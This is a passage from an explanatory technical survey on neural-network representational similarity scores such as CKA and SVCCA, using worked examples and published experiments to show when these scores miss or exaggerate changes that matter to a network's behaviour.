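The main result of the paper is a bound on the variance of this estimator. With $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons, all drawn at random, let $\varepsilon = 1/n + 1/p_1 + 1/p_2$. Then:

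$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\widehat{\text{CKD}}^2\right) < C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right]$$

The constant $C$ depends on the fourth moments of the activations, which must be finite. The first term shrinks as the two networks become more alike, so the estimate is most precise for similar networks. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space. This is useful for images and text, where many other statistical problems need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

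The three parts of $\varepsilon$ add up, so when there are few neurons, adding inputs reduces $\varepsilon$ only so far. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 reduces it only to 0.0201, about the same as keeping 100 inputs and doubling the neurons to 200 per system. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise using about as many inputs as neurons. They found the predicted pattern in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and in recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques.

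The bound shows how fast the error shrinks, but it doesn't provide a usable error bar because Xiong and colleagues did not try to find a tight constant. To estimate the error, they recommend bootstrapping, which means recomputing the distance many times on random resamples of both inputs and neurons. Bootstrapping becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, so they suggest a permutation test for that case. CKD also changes when one network's activations are simply larger, a problem that CKA's normalisation solves. The guarantees hold for the distance but not for CKA, and the researchers leave a comparable analysis of CKA to future work.

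## Why can a change that decides a task leave both scores almost unmoved?

CKA and SVCCA each summarise a whole representation, but a task may depend on a single direction within it. If the activations vary little along that direction, a change to it can ruin the network's performance on the task and still leave both scores close to 1.

### An example with eleven directions

Suppose a layer of network A has eleven neurons whose activations are uncorrelated over the comparison inputs. Ten of them have a variance of 10 each and carry information irrelevant to the task, such as the length or topic of a text. The eleventh is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its variance is 1. Its sign gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and the readout uses only that sign, so the network is 100% accurate.

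Network B has the same first ten neurons, but its eleventh is +1 or −1 at random, with no relation to the answer. That neuron's variance is still 1. The old readout is now right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Training a new readout wouldn't help, because the answer is no longer anywhere in the layer.

Linear CKA adds up squared covariances. Between the two networks, ten pairs of neurons have a covariance of 10, and every other pair has a covariance of 0. Within each network, the variances are 10 (ten times) and 1 (once). The score is therefore:

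$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10 \times 10^2 + 0^2}{\sqrt{10 \times 10^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{10 \times 10^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.999$$

A paper that rounds to two decimals would print this as 1.00.

For SVCCA, the total variance is 10 × 10 + 1 = 101. The ten large directions hold 100/101 of it, or 99.01%, so a 99% cutoff keeps those ten and drops the eleventh from both networks. The remaining directions are identical in both networks, so all ten canonical correlations equal 1, and so does their mean, the SVCCA score. If the researcher keeps all eleven directions, the last correlation is 0 and the score is 10/11, about 0.91.

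SVCCA's threshold can also be read as 99% of the sum of the singular values. This cutoff would still keep all eleven, because the ten large ones make up only 96.9% of that sum.

Each neuron in the example is a principal component only to keep the arithmetic simple. Rotating the activations changes neither score, so the values would be the same if a rotation spread each of the eleven signals over many neurons. The values are exact only for unlimited inputs, because in a finite sample the random signal would correlate slightly with the others by chance.

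### How the loss depends on variance

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the general rule for CKA. They replace the $k$-th principal component of a representation $X$ with random noise of the same variance and call the result $\tilde X_k$. With many inputs, the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the other components, and the eigenvalue formula for CKA reduces to:

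$$\text{CKA}(X, \tilde X_k) \approx \frac{\sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For a small component, CKA's loss is roughly proportional to the square of the component's variance. SVCCA's loss is $1/r$ if the component is among the $r$ retained directions, and 0 if the cutoff removes it. The table shows both scores for the example as the variance of the eleventh direction changes.

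| Variance of the eleventh direction | Linear CKA | SVCCA (99% of variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.526 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.91 |

The change ruins the task equally in every row. CKA falls from almost 1 to almost 0 down the table, while SVCCA falls once, by 0.09, just above a variance of 1, and then stays constant. SVCCA's drop is that large only because the layer has so few directions. If SVCCA keeps 200 directions, ruining one lowers the score by only 0.005.

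Cloos and colleagues checked their formula on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, replacing one component at a time, and the CKA scores closely followed the predicted curve. They also started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to maximise its similarity to a recording. The recording's highest-variance component appeared first in this artificial dataset. Under CKA, the low-variance components appeared only when the score was already high.

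One of the recordings came from monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The artificial data reached a CKA near 1 with this recording, yet a linear decoder identified the required judgement less accurately from the artificial data than from the real data. The order in which components appear may partly reflect the optimisation method, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, but the final dataset's high score and missing task information don't depend on that order.

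Normalised Bures similarity, a relative of CKA, does not square the variances. Its score falls in proportion to the variance of the changed component, so in the example it is 100/101, or 0.990. The angular Procrustes score takes the arccosine of that value and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.91. Applying the same transformation to CKA gives 0.97. The arccosine makes small losses easier to see by stretching out differences near 1, but it can't change the order in which a measure ranks pairs of networks.

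### Variance in real networks

In some language models, variance is far more concentrated than in the example. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and large values in versions of GPT-2. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the largest activations reach only 30 to 40, in the final layers. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without them need hundreds.

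Suppose one component holds 90% of a layer's variance and a hundred others share the rest equally. If we replace all hundred with noise, CKA is still 90²/(90² + 100 × 0.1²), or 0.9999. SVCCA drops to about 0.01, because it keeps 91 directions and only one of them still matches. A dominant component can therefore make CKA miss almost any change in the other components, while SVCCA mainly misses changes in directions below its cutoff or in a few of the many directions it keeps.

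Dominant dimensions distort other similarity scores too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in four languages inside Google's Gemma models. Individual dimensions of the residual stream had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and substantially inflated the cosine similarity between languages, so the researchers set them to zero before comparing. CKA is less exposed to this problem because it subtracts each dimension's mean across inputs, so a large dimension can dominate the score only if its value varies between inputs.

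None of this shows that the features a task needs are among the low-variance ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give evidence for that in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to compute two features of a list of binary values, with a separate output for each, so that both features had the same role in the task. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. The network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 neurons, and it computed both features perfectly on examples it had not seen.

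They then measured how much of the last hidden layer's variance each feature explained, using a linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. If each feature were a principal component, replacing the hard one with noise would lower CKA by at most 5²/(50² + 5²), or about 0.01, even though accuracy on one of the network's two outputs would fall to chance.

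In the original experiments, Lampinen and colleagues directly tested what truncation removes by keeping only the top principal components of one network's layer. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Learning order explains part of the gap. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing long after they have mastered it, especially while they are learning the hard one. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, with different intermediate steps. To allow for this, the researchers measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant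 inputs, instead of only by the final answer. With this broader measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both together.

Rarer features also took up less variance. In networks trained on four features, those present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though the networks computed all of them perfectly. Part of this difference is expected, because a feature that adds a fixed vector to the activations when it is present has a variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often it occurs. This is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones.

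The pattern has exceptions. In one experiment, image classifiers with residual connections, which add each block's output to its input, gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned shape most slowly. Fully trained small networks gave slightly more variance to the hard feature when the researchers used Adam, a common optimiser, with moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). The experiments show that equally important features can have very unequal variance, but not which features have low variance in a large language model, because all the networks were small and the tasks artificial.

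To show how this affects comparisons between networks, the follow-up uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), a family of methods from neuroscience that, like CKA, compares two matrices of similarities or distances between inputs. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

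CKA might not give the same results. Cloos and colleagues confirm that one form of RSA, which compares centred distances by their cosine, is equivalent to CKA, but they find that two commonly used forms are mostly independent of CKA. One of those two compares distances by correlation, as the original Lampinen experiments do. Still, the variance explained by each feature doesn't depend on RSA, and CKA's weighting by variance follows from its formula.

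Shared variation can hide differences in task-relevant signals. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) simulates two systems whose task-relevant signals agree to a fixed degree, then adds shared fluctuations unrelated to the task. The RSA score soon levels off as the irrelevant agreement outweighs the relevant part. The ten large directions in the example above act like these shared fluctuations.

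Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance and weighting every direction equally introduces another large bias, because most directions may be noise. In their two-feature network, the last hidden layer has 64 dimensions, but the two outputs can depend on at most two of them. An equally weighted score that kept all 64 would fall by only 1/64, or about 0.016, if the hard feature's direction changed, and by the same amount if the change affected a direction that no output uses.

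### Signals on few inputs

So far, the eleventh direction has been active on every comparison input. Suppose instead that it is 0 on 99% of them and plus or minus $\sqrt{10}$ on the remaining 1%. When it is active, its variance is 10, the same as that of the other directions. Over all the inputs, it is only 0.1. If the second network again has an independent signal in its place, active equally rarely, the score is:

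$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1000}{1000 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99999$$

If computed only on the inputs where the signal is active, CKA would be 10/11, or 0.91. For a rare signal, the reduction in CKA shrinks with the square of the fraction of inputs on which the signal is active, so if that fraction is 1%, the reduction is about 10,000 times smaller. SVCCA, when set to keep 99% of the variance, drops the signal's direction unless the signal is active on more than about 10% of the inputs.

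A sample of 1,000 inputs would contain only about ten on which the direction is active, and sampling error would be much larger than a loss of 0.00001. Collecting more inputs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the loss larger. Restricting the comparison to inputs on which the direction is active makes the loss larger.

Changes to the IOI circuit are probably diluted in this way whenever the comparison inputs are ordinary text, because ordinary text seldom has the form of an IOI prompt. Some of the circuit's heads, such as the induction heads, are presumably active on many other texts too, so the dilution will vary between heads.

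### Signals at few tokens

Even on an IOI prompt, the circuit acts at only a few tokens. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, and the Name Movers attend to "Mary" from the last one. Suppose the activation along the eleventh direction is +1 or −1 at the last token and 0 at the other 13. If we average over tokens to get one row per text, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka did, the signal shrinks to 1/14 of its size and its variance to 1/196.

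The effect on CKA depends on how the values of the other ten directions vary across the tokens of a text. If each direction keeps the same value throughout the text, as the topic might, averaging leaves its variance at 10, and CKA drops by about 0.00000003. If the values are independent from token to token, averaging reduces their variance too, to 10/14, and CKA drops by about 0.000005. Both drops are far smaller than the 0.001 we would get by comparing only the last token. Real activations are presumably somewhere between these two cases.

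Another common choice is to give every token its own row. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) does this at 11 sites in every layer, stacking all non-padding tokens from all the texts. With one row per token, the signal in the example is active on one row in 14, and the loss is again about 0.000005. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) also compares models across token positions, using the outputs of their attention and MLP blocks. It treats CKA as a summary of each layer and cautions that the score doesn't identify which features two models share.

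*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) instead computes CKA only at the last token of the input. In IOI, the Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads write their outputs at that token, but the Duplicate Token and Induction heads write theirs at the second "John", so a change in these earlier heads could affect the score only through its effect on later heads.

Joining the tokens' activations end to end, into one very long row per text, doesn't avoid the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the encoders of small transformers that had to report eight features of a 40-letter sequence, each of which depended on one to four letters. None of the features explained much of the variance. At the last layer before the output, the researchers looked only at the position where the model reports each feature. There, simpler features explained more of the variance than complex ones, as usual.

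### Signals in a sum of many components

GPT-2 small's final residual stream is a sum of 157 terms, 144 of them head outputs. Suppose, unrealistically, that these terms are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the variance in every direction. If an unrelated signal of the same size replaces one head's output, the covariance between the old and new streams is 156/157 of the variance in each direction. CKA is the square of this, 0.987, and SVCCA is about 0.994. If we compared only the changed head's output, both scores would be 0.

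In a real model, the terms are far from equal, so a head that writes little will affect the scores less than an equal share would, and one that writes a lot will affect them more. But the stream always carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so neighbouring points in it tend to be similar. Kornblith and colleagues found this in a ResNet, an image classifier that also adds each block's output to a running sum. Activations taken after the additions were similar to one another by CKA, but activations from inside the blocks were not.

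Summation can also hide a change completely. If one head stops writing a vector and another head at the same layer starts writing it, the total is unchanged, so any score computed on the stream after that layer is exactly 1. Comparing each head's output separately would reveal the change.

### The missing readout

Neither score uses the readout weights, so both can miss a difference in the outputs as well as in the mechanism. Suppose network C has the same activations as network A, but its readout uses the sign of the first neuron instead of the eleventh. C is right half the time, yet both scores between A and C are 1. They would stay at 1 for any choice of threshold, comparison inputs or token position.

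Reversing the sign of the eleventh neuron gives a similar result. The network would be wrong on every input with A's readout, but right on every input with a readout that reverses the sign again. Both scores are 1 in either case because they ignore reflections.

How much a direction's variance matters also depends on the readout. If the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, a direction with variance $\lambda$ and weight $w$ contributes $w^2\lambda$ to the output's variance, but CKA uses only $\lambda$. A direction with variance 1 and weight 10 contributes 100, while one with variance 10 and weight 0.1 contributes 0.1.

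Lampinen and colleagues found evidence that trained networks amplify low-variance features in this way. For each feature, they subtracted the activations predicted when it was absent from those predicted when it was present, then shifted the network's activations by positive or negative multiples of the difference. This could flip the network's answer for one feature on every input without changing the answer for the other, unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller shift than for the easy one, so the network was more sensitive to movement along the direction with less variance.

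A change to the readout can still show up later in the network. If fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, representations before that layer stay identical on the same inputs and score 1. Layer 10 may add something different to the residual stream, so a score computed after it can fall, though the dilution already described can keep the drop small. If only the final weights that produce the logits change, every hidden representation stays the same, and detecting the change requires comparing the outputs.

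### Where the scores do react

These examples show that a decisive change can leave the scores high, but many decisive changes will lower them. If a circuit writes a high-variance signal on many of the comparison inputs, CKA will fall when that signal changes. In the first example, ruining an eleventh direction with a variance of 30 lowers CKA to 0.53. A change to the easy feature in the Lampinen experiments, which accounts for over half of the layer's variance, would probably lower the scores noticeably.

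Deleting a large component has a similar effect. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removes the leading principal components from artificial data in which the $i$-th component has variance proportional to $1/i^2$. Deleting only the first component lowers CKA sharply, to about 0.28 by the eigenvalue formula if there are many components. After the first 30 are removed, debiased CKA is close to zero or negative.

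But CKA reacts just as strongly to a large change that has no effect on the task. Suppose network A gains a twelfth neuron that carries random noise with variance 100, and the readout ignores it. The network still answers every question correctly, but CKA between the old and new versions is $\sqrt{1001/11001}$, about 0.30. SVCCA stays at 1 because the ten directions it retains from the old network all have exact matches in the new one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a general version of this result for noise spread over many neurons. With strong enough noise, CKA between two otherwise identical representations falls to on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the original representation and $P$ is the number of rows. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 rows, that is about 0.1.

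## Do the scores follow what networks do?

Most of the last section's examples used invented activations. To find out whether the scores miss important changes in trained networks, we need to compare them with an independent measure, such as accuracy on a task. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) made this comparison for several scores in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*.

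*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* treats a score as a way to tell whether two representations are essentially the same or importantly different. A good score must therefore be sensitive, reacting to changes that affect behaviour, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. The paper tests linear CKA, PWCCA, two unweighted forms of CCA, and a classical measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance.

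The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. For two representations of equal width:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Y - XQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding and colleagues centre each representation and scale it to a total size of 1, so the distance is 0 if two representations differ only by a rotation and never exceeds 2. With this scaling, the distance equals 2 minus twice the normalised Bures similarity from the last section. The numerator of linear CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, so a few large shared directions dominate CKA more than the Procrustes distance.

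### Two tests on BERT

The first experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues took pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed and compared each layer of the first model with every layer of both. They expected layer 7 of one model to resemble layer 7 of the other. By PWCCA, though, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance performed between the two, distinguishing layers only when they were at least four or five layers apart.

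To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They then trained a linear probe, a linear classifier on the frozen representation, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the intact and reduced representations exceeded the usual distance between representations from networks trained with different random seeds.

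| Score | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA detected the change first, even though its threshold was high because PWCCA scores networks that differ only in random seed as quite dissimilar.

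The eigenvalue formula for CKA explains its late reaction. If $X_k$ keeps only the $k$ largest components of $X$, then:

$$\text{CKA}(X, X_k) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Normalised Bures similarity has the same form but uses variances instead of squared variances. If the deleted components are each small, they can together hold half of the variance but only 2% of the sum of squared variances. CKA is then 0.99, while the Bures similarity is 0.71.

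Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA, and PWCCA's good result does not apply to it. As usually defined, SVCCA equals 1 whenever one representation contains everything in the other, so it would stay at 1 in this test no matter how many components were missing.

### Rank correlations with behaviour

Both tests rely on intuitions about what should count as a difference, and the intuition about random seeds is questionable because the seed sometimes affects behaviour. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the intuitions with measured accuracy. They chose the most accurate representation in a set as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. They then calculated the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. It is 1 if both put the representations in the same order, and around 0 if they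 are unrelated.

They did this for 30,480 examples in total. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, averaged over layers when a test covers more than one. The first six rows use BERT models, and the last three use ResNet-14 image classifiers.

| What varies | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe for matching questions with answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
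| Seed and layer depth | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
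| Seed and layer depth | Probe for CIFAR-100 classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer depth | Probe for house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

PWCCA has no values for the image models because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

CKA has the highest correlation wherever layer depth varies, which fits its success at matching layers in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. Its lead is clear over PWCCA but small over the Procrustes distance, and on images the lead disappears under a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau. The depth tests are also fairly easy. Probe accuracy changes a lot with depth, so a score that puts the layers in roughly the right order will do well, even if it cannot detect a change within one layer.

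CKA did much worse than the other two scores when the researchers deleted components. It also did worst in the test with fine-tuning seeds, which used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it. All three scores correlated with these differences, although the researchers computed the scores only on ordinary sentences. Some of the sensitivity to random seeds that counted against PWCCA in the first test therefore reflects real differences in behaviour.

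No score did well when both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, or on corrupted images. The corrupted-image test supplies 26,600 of the 30,480 examples, so the positive results rest on at most 3,880. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in the language tests, or that two sources of random variation are harder to account for than one. They also say we shouldn't expect any score to reach a correlation of 1, because each test measures one behaviour while a representation can differ in many other ways.

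### False alarms

A score can also fall when nothing relevant has changed. In the eleven-direction example, adding a noise neuron that the readout ignored lowered CKA to about 0.30 without changing any answers. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that CKA can fall much further without added noise if the activations for some of the inputs all move in the same direction.

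Take a centred representation $X$ and leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, the set $S$, where they are. Shift the activations of all the other inputs by a distance $c$ in one direction, and call the result $X_c$. Then:

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}(X, X_c) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

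Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average activation vector of the inputs that stayed in place. $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It is 1 if one component holds all the variance and $p$ if all $p$ components have equal variance.

When $c$ is large, the shift outweighs everything else in $X_c$, so the centred similarity matrix of $X_c$ shows little more than which inputs moved and which stayed. CKA compares this two-group pattern with the original similarities, so it is low unless the two groups were already far apart in $X$. The direction of the shift has almost no effect on the score, but it matters for the network's behaviour, because the shift doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it.

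In the eleven-direction example, suppose we increase the eleventh activation for the half of the inputs where it is +1. Its sign stays the same, so the network's answers don't change, but as the increase grows, CKA between the old and new versions falls towards $1/\sqrt{1001}$, or about 0.03. SVCCA with a 99% cutoff eventually drops to 0, because it keeps only the eleventh direction from the new version, which is the one direction it discarded from the old version.

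The theorem also covers a single outlier. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, and the participation ratio is 10. The limit is then about $\sqrt{10}/9{,}999$, or 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

Davari and colleagues tested how far the activations have to move in practice. In one experiment, they drew 10,000 artificial points from each of two separate 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement of points within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. RBF CKA did the same at larger bandwidths. At a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, its score did not change, but RBF CKA with that bandwidth was also worse at matching layers in Kornblith and colleagues' tests.

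They then recorded the activations for 10,000 images in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. When they shifted the activations of a whole class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, CKA fell to near 0, even though the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly from either the original or the shifted activations. Shifting the activations of a single image could also lower CKA drastically, but only over a much greater distance.

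Such outliers occur in trained networks. As Davari and colleagues recount, Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the later layers of very wide or deep networks have high CKA with one another. These layers form a block on a map of the scores between all pairs of layers, a pattern known as block structure. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. If the same inputs have outsized activations in every one of these layers, they dominate all the similarity matrices, and CKA is high regardless of what happens to the other inputs. An outlier can therefore push CKA towards 0 if only one representation has it, or towards 1 if both do. Researchers can check whether outliers explain a block by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the map.

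### Changing the score on purpose

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they chose. They started from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and continued training it to preserve its original outputs while bringing its map of CKA scores between layers closer to a target. Accuracy was 85.4% when they raised the similarity between the first and last layers, 85.5% when they raised it between all layers, and 85.4% when they lowered it between all layers. With RBF CKA, the lowest accuracy was 84.3%.

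They could make the map look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot while keeping accuracy above 85%. In larger image classifiers, they removed the patterns associated with extra width. For example, a network five times the standard width ended up with almost the same map as the standard network, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.2%.

In the last hidden layer of a network trained for high similarity between layers, a group of images from one class had moved away from the rest in a single direction. This is roughly the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although the training objective did not specify it.

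These results show that CKA can change almost independently of accuracy, but not that it often does so in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications. They are most concerned about cases where a researcher doesn't know or control how a model was produced, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

Researchers have met a similar problem without trying to manipulate the score. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) wanted the networks in an ensemble (a group whose outputs or features are combined) to learn different things. He trained them one after another and penalized high CKA between the new network and a randomly chosen earlier one.

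The penalty helped image classifiers. A linear probe trained on the ensemble's combined features recognised classes from a different dataset with 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for an ensemble of networks that differed only in their random seeds. The penalty made no difference for small language models. Their prediction error on unfamiliar text was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without, and four variations of the method did no better.

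The penalty lowered CKA between the language models' representations. However, when Yunis applied CKA to the gradients of the prediction error, which show how each model's error would respond to changes in its activations, the similarity was as high as before. He concludes that the models satisfied the penalty while still behaving very similarly. He suggests that language modelling takes up more of a network's capacity than image classification does, which makes a truly different solution harder to find. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it separately.

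### When function determines representation

These experiments leave open whether function constrains representation at all. Braun and colleagues answer this exactly for two-layer linear networks, which compute:

$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2h$$

As in the argument for CCA's invariance, the readout $W_2$ can compensate for any invertible matrix $Q$ applied to the hidden activations, so the outputs stay the same. The similarity between inputs $i$ and $j$, however, changes as follows:

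$$h_i^\top h_j \;\longrightarrow\; h_i^\top Q^\top Q\,h_j$$

This generally changes linear CKA, so the same function can have different representations. Conversely, altering only $W_2$ changes the function but not the hidden activations, as with the changed readout in the last section.

The paper also describes every set of weights that solves a given task with the lowest possible training error. These solutions can vary in more ways than $Q$ allows, because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels any interference. In a task about placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. The network still solves the task, but the similarities between its activations no longer reflect the hierarchy.

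They then consider what happens if the solution must also keep some quantity as small as possible.

| Quantity kept small, besides the training error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| None | Almost arbitrary |
| Size of the overall map, $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Size of the hidden activations and readout, $\sum_n\lVert h_n\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Determined by the training data |
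| Size of both sets of weights, $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Determined by the training data |

Within each of the last two rows, the hidden activations of any two solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection. Linear CKA ignores both, so it must be 1 between those solutions. But the two rows generally have different similarity matrices, so CKA between a solution from one row and a solution from the other can be below 1 even if they compute the same function. The matrices are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

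The solutions in the third row are exactly the ones that best withstand a little random noise in all the weights, provided the noise levels are suitably scaled. Noise in $W_2$ multiplies the hidden activations, and noise in $W_1$ passes through the readout. With this scaling, the expected increase in error is proportional to the quantity in the third row, plus a constant.

Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, because it adds a term that depends only on the overall map $W_2W_1$ and so leaves the hidden layer almost as free as before. Good accuracy on new data barely constrains the hidden layer either, so a researcher cannot assume that two networks have similar representations just because both generalise well.

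Braun and colleagues extended the idea to networks with ReLUs, neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also altered networks without changing their outputs at all, for instance by adding neurons with no outgoing weights, like the noise neuron in the eleven-direction example. Networks with added or rescaled neurons had the same test error at first but, as in the linear case, deteriorated faster when the weights became noisy.

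This gives some support to comparing representations in practice. Common training methods tend to favour small weights, so networks trained in similar ways may be more comparable than the full range of solutions would suggest. But Braun and colleagues treat this preference for small weights as a tendency that researchers have to justify in each case. Their simulated comparisons used RSA and linear regression, not CKA. The analysis still applies to linear CKA, because it describes the similarities between inputs from which linear CKA is computed.

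Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that function is more constraining than this, because a hard task has few solutions and networks that solve it must therefore resemble one another. They first assume that two nonlinear networks' representations match at two adjacent layers, up to a linear map and a constant shift. If the task makes real use of every neuron's nonlinearity in the first of these layers, the individual neurons must match too, up to order and scale. A second theorem shows that if two networks match at the last layer and contain no redundant neurons, their earlier layers also match, apart from exceptional choices of weights.

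The two papers are consistent with each other. In a linear network, the next layer can undo any invertible $Q$. A ReLU between the layers removes most of that freedom, because mixing the neurons before the ReLU usually changes its output in a way no later linear step can undo. Braun and colleagues' ReLU networks keep some freedom because they contain spare or duplicated neurons, which Yamins and Nayebi exclude by an assumption they acknowledge needs testing. The assumption seems strong for language models, since GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail.

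Even when the theorems apply, matching neurons do not guarantee a high CKA, because duplicating or rescaling one neuron changes the similarities between inputs. Yamins and Nayebi show that such changes can completely dominate an RSA score, and they show analogous results for linear CKA. They also prove that a nearly perfect linear CKA guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes match after scaling. The "nearly perfect" condition matters, because in the eleven-direction example CKA could be 0.999 even when the answer was lost entirely.

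### Language models that agree and disagree

Ding and colleagues' language experiments used BERT models, which are small by current standards. Later studies of models that generate text also find that the scores are loosely related to behaviour. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (2023) trained models of several sizes on an artificial language with hierarchical structure. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on which representation the researchers compared.

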